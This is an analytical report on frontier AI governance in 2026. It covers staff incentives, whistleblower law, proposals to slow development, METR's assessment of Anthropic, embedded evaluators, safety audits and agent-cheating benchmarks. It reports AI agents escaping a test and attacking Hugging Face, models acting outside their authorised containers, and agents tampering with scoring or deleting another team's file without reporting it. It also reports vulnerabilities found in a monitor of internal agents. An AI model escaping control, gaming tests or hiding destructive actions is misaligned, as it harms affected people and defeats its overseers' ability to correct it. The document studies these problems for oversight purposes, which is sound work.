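Employees who stay now have a lot of money at stake. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If a delayed launch cut the share price by 10 percent, they would lose an average of about $4.4 million each on paper.

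The mean overstates a typical employee's stake, because a few people own most of the shares. Each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion. If the estimate includes their stakes, which is unclear, everyone else has at most $92 billion, or about $17 million each. Early employees probably hold much more than recent ones. If 500 early employees owned 70 percent of that $92 billion, they would have about $129 million each, and the remaining employees would have less than $6 million each. A 10 percent fall in the share price would then cost a typical employee under $600,000.

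The shares fell by almost that much in their first three days of trading. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they closed at $87.64 on the third day, 9.8 percent below the first day's close. Employees who lived through that might be less shocked by the cost of one careful delay. But they may be able to prevent a delay, unlike an ordinary market swing.

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027, so bad news this winter would hurt them more than bad news next summer. Anthropic still announced its pause on November 30, so employees' shares evidently didn't prevent that decision, though a longer pause would be a harder test for employees.

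Wealth can also make it easier to speak up. Someone with $6 million in shares that the company can't take back can afford to resign, while a recent hire with a mortgage and a work visa may not be able to. Shares are most likely to keep employees quiet when they haven't fully vested, or when the company can take them away from critics, as OpenAI once threatened to do.

Anthropic's staff have also promised to give much of this money away. The founders' pledge of 80 percent was worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the prospectus calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half the staff take part in a donation programme. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that Anthropic will add roughly $53 billion, matching longer-serving employees' shares three to one and newer employees' shares one to one.

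These pledges weaken the selfish reason to protect the share price. A founder with $20 billion who keeps a fifth of it would personally lose $400 million in a 10 percent fall, but the founder's charities would lose another $1.6 billion. The matching programme increases charities' potential losses. A longer-serving employee who donates $1 million in shares sends $4 million to charity, which a 10 percent fall would reduce by $400,000. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. An employee who agrees could sincerely believe that delaying a launch costs lives, and would find that belief easier to defend to colleagues than a wish to be rich.

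### How small exceptions become normal

Even well-intentioned employees who own no shares in their company can gradually get used to danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart, killing its seven crew members. Vaughan rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule.

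Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that it had. They ran tests, concluded that the seal had a wide enough safety margin and a working backup, and accepted the risk through the proper procedures. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made the damage look less alarming. Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance".

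The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A presidential commission later found seal damage on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures below 18°C, but on only three of 20 warmer ones. The engineers had not presented this comparison. Their case looked weak partly because everyone involved had already approved so many flights with damaged seals.

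At an AI company, too, staff could fail as a check without anyone silencing them. If a team sees its models break small rules every week and nothing terrible happens, it may stop treating these violations as a warning, and new colleagues may never learn that the team once did.

The closest public parallel to Vaughan's case is OpenAI's decision to continue its tests despite several warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. The repeated losses of control that California alleges would be an even closer parallel, if the state proves them. Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy are less similar, because the company published them. After the escapes this summer, both companies said they had paused some evaluations to add monitoring and guardrails. Organisations that had come to consider such escapes normal would be less likely to do that.

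Outsiders can't tell how common the pattern is, because they lack the internal records that Vaughan had. To see whether a company now tolerates what it would have stopped a year ago, they would need a dated list of incidents and the decision that followed each one. Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally used models had acted outside their authorised containers. In a September 2 letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic's reply hadn't addressed the question or included the logs he wanted.

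### Legal protection for people who speak out

California's SB 53 now protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

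The protection has large gaps. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a danger to 49 people would apparently not count, whereas New York law protects warnings about a danger to even one person.

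Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide which. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Contractors get no protection, although developers often hire them to test models.

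All employees are protected if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, including SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An Anthropic employee who had access to a full Risk Report and reasonably believed the public version was deceptive could therefore tell the attorney general. The section covers only warnings to officials and inside the company, so it does not protect employees who go to a journalist or post on social media, and it would not have covered Coxon's posts.

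In a retaliation case, the employee has to show only that the warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Motives can still be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even SB 53 would probably protect concerns like hers only if she reasonably believed that the product broke a law.

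The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, about what Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter. A lawsuit is a better deterrent, because a dismissed researcher could seek damages for lost pay and perhaps for unvested shares worth millions.

Federal law has no whistleblower protection specifically for AI employees. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover warnings about substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, with no 50-person threshold. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill had seen no action since its referral to committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment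 to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

A draft of the broader Great American AI Act also protected whistleblowers, but its sponsors left those provisions out when they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post analysing the bill, explains that developers would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if it did no harm. These reports could provide some of the missing evidence on whether companies are getting used to small failures. An engineer could also use the bill's confidential channel to report an escape that her company had concealed, but the bill would not bar the company from firing her for it. The bill would also override SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting, so employees in California might lose their protection for reporting violations of those rules.

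## The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers also petitioned for a way to slow the whole industry at once, which no single employer could provide. If a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead to a rival, as in the race model described earlier, an agreement is the natural remedy. For example, if a developer that is six months ahead halves its pace, a rival that continues at full speed will catch up in a year. If both halve their pace, the leader stays ahead and both have twice as long to make each new model safe.

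### The July petition

The employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could change the pace of progress in ways that are hard to predict. The petition had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

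OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios, so it was hardly a revolt like the one at Google in 2018. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, but the petition committed nobody to doing so and required nothing of their employers. Still, senior researchers at competing companies had said publicly that competition was stopping them from being more careful, which made it harder to dismiss the idea as a complaint from outsiders.

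### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons to slow down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies' systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

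In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he now thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they have. Training and technical progress would continue.

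His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders lasting, employee-like access. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
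- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to hosting the embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require other developers to do the same. Of the proposed steps, this one put Anthropic at the least competitive disadvantage if it acted alone, since a company can host evaluators without slowing down. It still matters, because rivals will not trust a joint limit on the pace of development unless someone can see inside each company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike Anthropic's evaluators, who are there by invitation, bank supervisors answer to a government and have legal powers.

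Amodei thinks the most feasible global agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He likens the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. Those treaties give some reason to think rivals would agree to a limit. Compliance would be harder to verify, though, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a data centre is computing.

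### How rivals and the White House replied

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said the company didn't need to wait for one. Days earlier, Pachocki had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, agreed that development needs to slow.

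Google's position is less clear. DeepMind employees signed the petition, and according to a lawsuit filed in September, Google's leaders were among those who publicly supported a slowdown. But public support does not commit Google or Musk's company to a slower schedule.

President Trump pushed back on September 29, when he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies got official support for outside checks, but not for slowing down.

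Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and their leaders want a law that addresses public anxiety about AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump could still veto such a law.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law makes democratic coordination risky for the companies. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. Good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court thought that arguments against competition in an industry should be made to Congress.

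Judges have reason to be suspicious, because competitors can also agree to neglect safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

Some kinds of cooperation are legally much safer than others. Companies are generally allowed to petition the government together for a law that would slow them all down. Sharing test methods or warnings about an incident is less risky than agreeing on launch dates or on the size of the next training run. A company is also allowed to slow down by itself, for its own reasons.

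Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. On September 18, six days after his essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The subscribers face two difficulties. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest a real agreement, beyond similar behaviour, and executives who publicly endorse the same idea may not have made one. The subscribers must also show that the agreement harmed them, which will be hard if development never slowed. But even a weak suit can make company lawyers nervous, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers had each overpaid by $5 a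 month for a year, the companies could owe $1.8 billion.

When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November, most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Such guidance would ease companies' worries about government lawsuits, but customers could still sue. Only Congress could prevent those suits, by exempting the talks from antitrust law or by imposing the slowdown itself, which would make a private agreement unnecessary.

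The critics Hanley and Rao consider the antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to coordinate their pace could also protect their lead over smaller rivals, and a company that blames antitrust law for its speed has an excuse for not slowing down alone. Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption suggests that developers could already do a good deal without one. The best reply is that the legal risk is real, since the companies were sued within a week merely for their leaders' public statements. Congress could also limit abuse by requiring officials to attend the talks, banning discussion of prices or customers, and letting the exemption expire after a year or two.

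### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR, the AI testing organisation, has measured how fast Anthropic, one of these companies, was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

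On November 5 METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

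Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

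AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that finding new ideas takes both people and computers to run experiments. If people and computers matter about equally and the supply of computers doesn't grow any faster, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the speed-up may be about tenfold by now, because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

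An agreement among companies to limit only the size of their training runs would not restrict this source of speed. A limit on all the computing power used for research, like the common rule in Gan's model, would cover both the experiments and the AI systems that help design them.

### Whether the companies have slowed down

Most of the acceleration METR measured happened before Amodei called for a slowdown. The faster period runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and he published his essay less than seven weeks before METR's staff finished their work. The result therefore doesn't prove that he called for a slowdown while speeding up. He had given the acceleration as his first reason for slowing down. METR's assessment confirms that reason and provides a baseline for judging what Anthropic does next.

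Anthropic's earlier public statements are easier to criticise. In its August Risk Report, it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the speedup had passed two. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's own warning threshold.

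The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is tiny, but a company sounds safer saying it is just under a threshold than saying it may be over. In early November Anthropic's prospectus still said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic was also revising its prospectus for investors at the time.

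The models that came out that month show no obvious slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and the research group Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on its index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169 in early September, 67 days before. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the record would have risen 2.6 points over those 67 days, but it rose 5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record about a week later.

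Two launches are too few to establish a trend, and the developers may have done much of the work on them before September. But the releases showed no sign that the industry's leaders wanted to slow down. Anthropic's pause on new releases at the end of November is the first visible change at the company.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

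That reason is consistent with pacing, because a recipe for faster AI research would help every rival speed up. Keeping it secret also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular cut. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. One solution would be to show the evidence to a few officials bound to secrecy, so that people outside METR and Anthropic have seen it.

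Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned examination of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion. This loss is more serious than any redacted chart, because Amodei wants to slow down so that safety research can catch up, and the division of computing power would show whether it is getting the resources to do so. OpenAI broke its pledge to its Superalignment team, which is a good reason to check this rather than assume it.

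METR disclosed weaknesses of its own. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised a company's redactions. But it does not seem to have tailored its conclusions to please Anthropic or itself. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

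### Who has let evaluators in

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

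OpenAI named four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms appear there and in announcements by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and data |
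| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who noticed a problem and wanted to tell someone discreetly.

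OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible evaluators. He also describes a useful protection that lets Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something employees have told it. Apollo can't publish the information itself unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

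Outside testers can find problems even with narrow access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

None of these arrangements is known to let evaluators stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A worried evaluator can publish a report, but that can take months, and OpenAI's agents escaped and did their damage within days.

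### Whether companies should pace themselves

Karpf, the critic who observed that Anthropic is winning the race, objects that AI companies should not set their own pace. The record since September partly supports him. Anthropic chose its evaluators, removed most of their best evidence and dropped the check on its computing power. If the leading companies agreed on a pace among themselves, they would probably choose one that didn't seriously hurt any of their businesses.

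Amodei partly agrees. According to Stanton, he warned in an essay published on November 30 that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He proposed five principles for legislation, which White says include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep people involved in AI development. His best reply to Karpf is that American legislation has stalled, so for now, if companies don't pace themselves, nobody will. Voluntary steps can also give lawmakers something to build on, since METR's assessment has shown that outsiders can measure how fast a company is moving.

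That reply will be less convincing once Congress can act. Anthropic's voluntary measures will look like a sincere first step if it supports a binding limit that costs it money. If it supports only rules it already follows, Karpf will have the stronger argument.

### The promise at the listing

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as safety requires, whatever the business pressure. The promise replaces the written commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, but it is much vaguer. He named no test a model must pass, and nobody outside the company decides how much time is enough, so almost any launch date could be consistent with the promise.

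The current pause has been an easy test so far, because Anthropic began it three weeks after releasing a model that topped Epoch's index and had little catching up to do. The pause will become costly if a rival releases something clearly better while Anthropic is holding back a finished model. If releasing Anthropic's model would raise its revenue by 10 percent from the third-quarter rate, each month of delay would cost about $570 million. The promise will have held if Anthropic still waits until its embedded evaluators confirm that the missing safeguards work.

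Anthropic would break the commitment if it launched the model because of a rival's release or a disappointing quarter while its evaluators or its own safety staff still considered the safeguards inadequate. It could also break the commitment without launching anything, by holding models back from customers while using them to build their successors as fast as before. METR could look for this by repeating its assessment in 2027, but the assessment's margin of error is so wide that it might miss a modest slowdown. The abandoned check on computing power would be more informative, and Anthropic could let METR finish it now.

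## Whether companies with stronger commitments behave differently

Anthropic kept its limits on military use although doing so seriously harmed the company, but nobody knows what a company without a founding mission would have done in the same position. A better way to find out whether good intentions matter is to compare developers that promised a lot with those that promised less, such as xAI and Meta.

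Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023 to "understand the universe", and argued that an AI with this goal would find people too interesting to harm. The company began as a Nevada benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. OpenAI's spokesperson apparently didn't know about the change when comparing OpenAI's planned legal form to xAI's.

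Meta is an ordinary corporation whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. For years its most distinctive promise was openness, and it published the weights of its Llama models for others to use and modify. It also signed voluntary safety pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. xAI signed the Seoul pledge too.

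### Three audits of what companies promised

The White House pledge contained eight commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, Anthropic 24 and Apple only 4.

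In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Six signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had published no framework.

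The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. No company scored higher than a C+.

| Company | White House commitments met | Seoul framework score | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
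|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The two companies that started with a special mission lead or share the lead in all three audits. Of these five companies, xAI scored lowest in both audits that include it, though a few companies outside the table scored lower. But these scores largely measure what companies disclose.

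### What the audits can't see

Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit for a practice if they found no public evidence of it. Suppose two companies follow the same 24 practices, but one publishes all of them and the other only 12. The first would score 80 percent and the second 40 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, an area where some secrecy is sensible.

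A yes-or-no indicator also can't show how hard a company is trying. OpenAI got credit for advancing safety research in 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team. It would have got the same credit for testing its models whether testers had months or, as they later complained, only days. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio, many because they didn't make models that produce either.

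The Seoul audit scores companies' written promises without checking whether they were kept. xAI scored 21 percent on analysing and evaluating risks, the same as Anthropic. Yet Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had promised to share. An early draft of xAI's framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, omitted those limits. By the standard in the first section, xAI revised that safeguard, and an audit of the final version alone would miss the change.

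The audit assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still promised a pause, so the company's current policy might score differently. SaferAI, the nonprofit that carried out the audit, disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The AI Safety Index measures behaviour more directly, because it also considers test results, lawsuits and known incidents. When its letter grades are converted to numbers, Anthropic averages 3.0 out of 4.3 and OpenAI 2.3 in the three areas that depend most on policies and disclosure (safety frameworks, governance and information sharing). In the other three (risk assessment, current harms and existential safety), Anthropic averages 2.1 and OpenAI 1.9. Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore comes from better policies and more openness about them. But xAI averages only 0.7 in the first group and 0.2 in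 the second, so missing policies and disclosure alone don't explain its poor grade.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after failing to answer the institute's survey for the first time, which may have cost it some credit. The experts also cited reports that Grok had generated sexual abuse images of children on a large scale, however, and a completed survey would not have changed that. Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but it lost credit for enforcing an agreement that banned criticism of the company.

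The graders' judgments are not entirely consistent. They noted that most of the companies now seek military work, but explicitly counted this against only Anthropic. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. A careful company could still disagree with that call.

The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing grades will pressure companies to improve, since competition may reward profit over safety. If the pressure works, a company that cares only about its reputation will have more reason to publish impressive policies, and the grades will become a poorer guide to its intentions.

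A company can also rank high while commitments weaken across the industry. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have put anything durable in their place. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do, yet Anthropic kept first place.

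### How often AI agents cheat

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model is tested on 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

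| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

xAI does badly here too, but Google doesn't fit the pattern. The gap between its best and worst models is 55 percentage points, larger than the 47 points between Anthropic's best model and Grok. Google's stated values can't have changed enough to explain that, so the difference must come mostly from how it built and trained the two models. Anthropic also cut its rate by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anyone who judged these companies by a single model could reach very different conclusions depending on which one they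 picked.

Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, but in tests by the start-up Gray Swan, four OpenAI models cheated less than any of Anthropic's. The difference may be partly chance, since the margin of error for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also has a conflict of interest, because its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. The start-up says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts, but it also sells private tests to developers. I know of no sign that the conflict affected the results, but another organisation should repeat the tests before anyone relies on OpenAI's first place.

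The ranking also changes with the kind of misbehaviour, so a company can look careful on one test and careless on another. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting hidden instructions that an attacker plants in the material an agent reads.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside a task's permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. An AI monitor reads each model's reasoning and actions, but it can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher than reported. No developer's models were free of the problem, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's strong commitments had not removed this behaviour from Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at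 the time, which recognised the rules in its reasoning but made exceptions for itself.

Low rates of cheating are also weak evidence of good intentions, because cheating makes a product worse. A developer that cared only about profit would still try to stop its agents from deleting customers' files. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models. OpenAI had another reason to prevent cheating after July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

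### Models that companies held back

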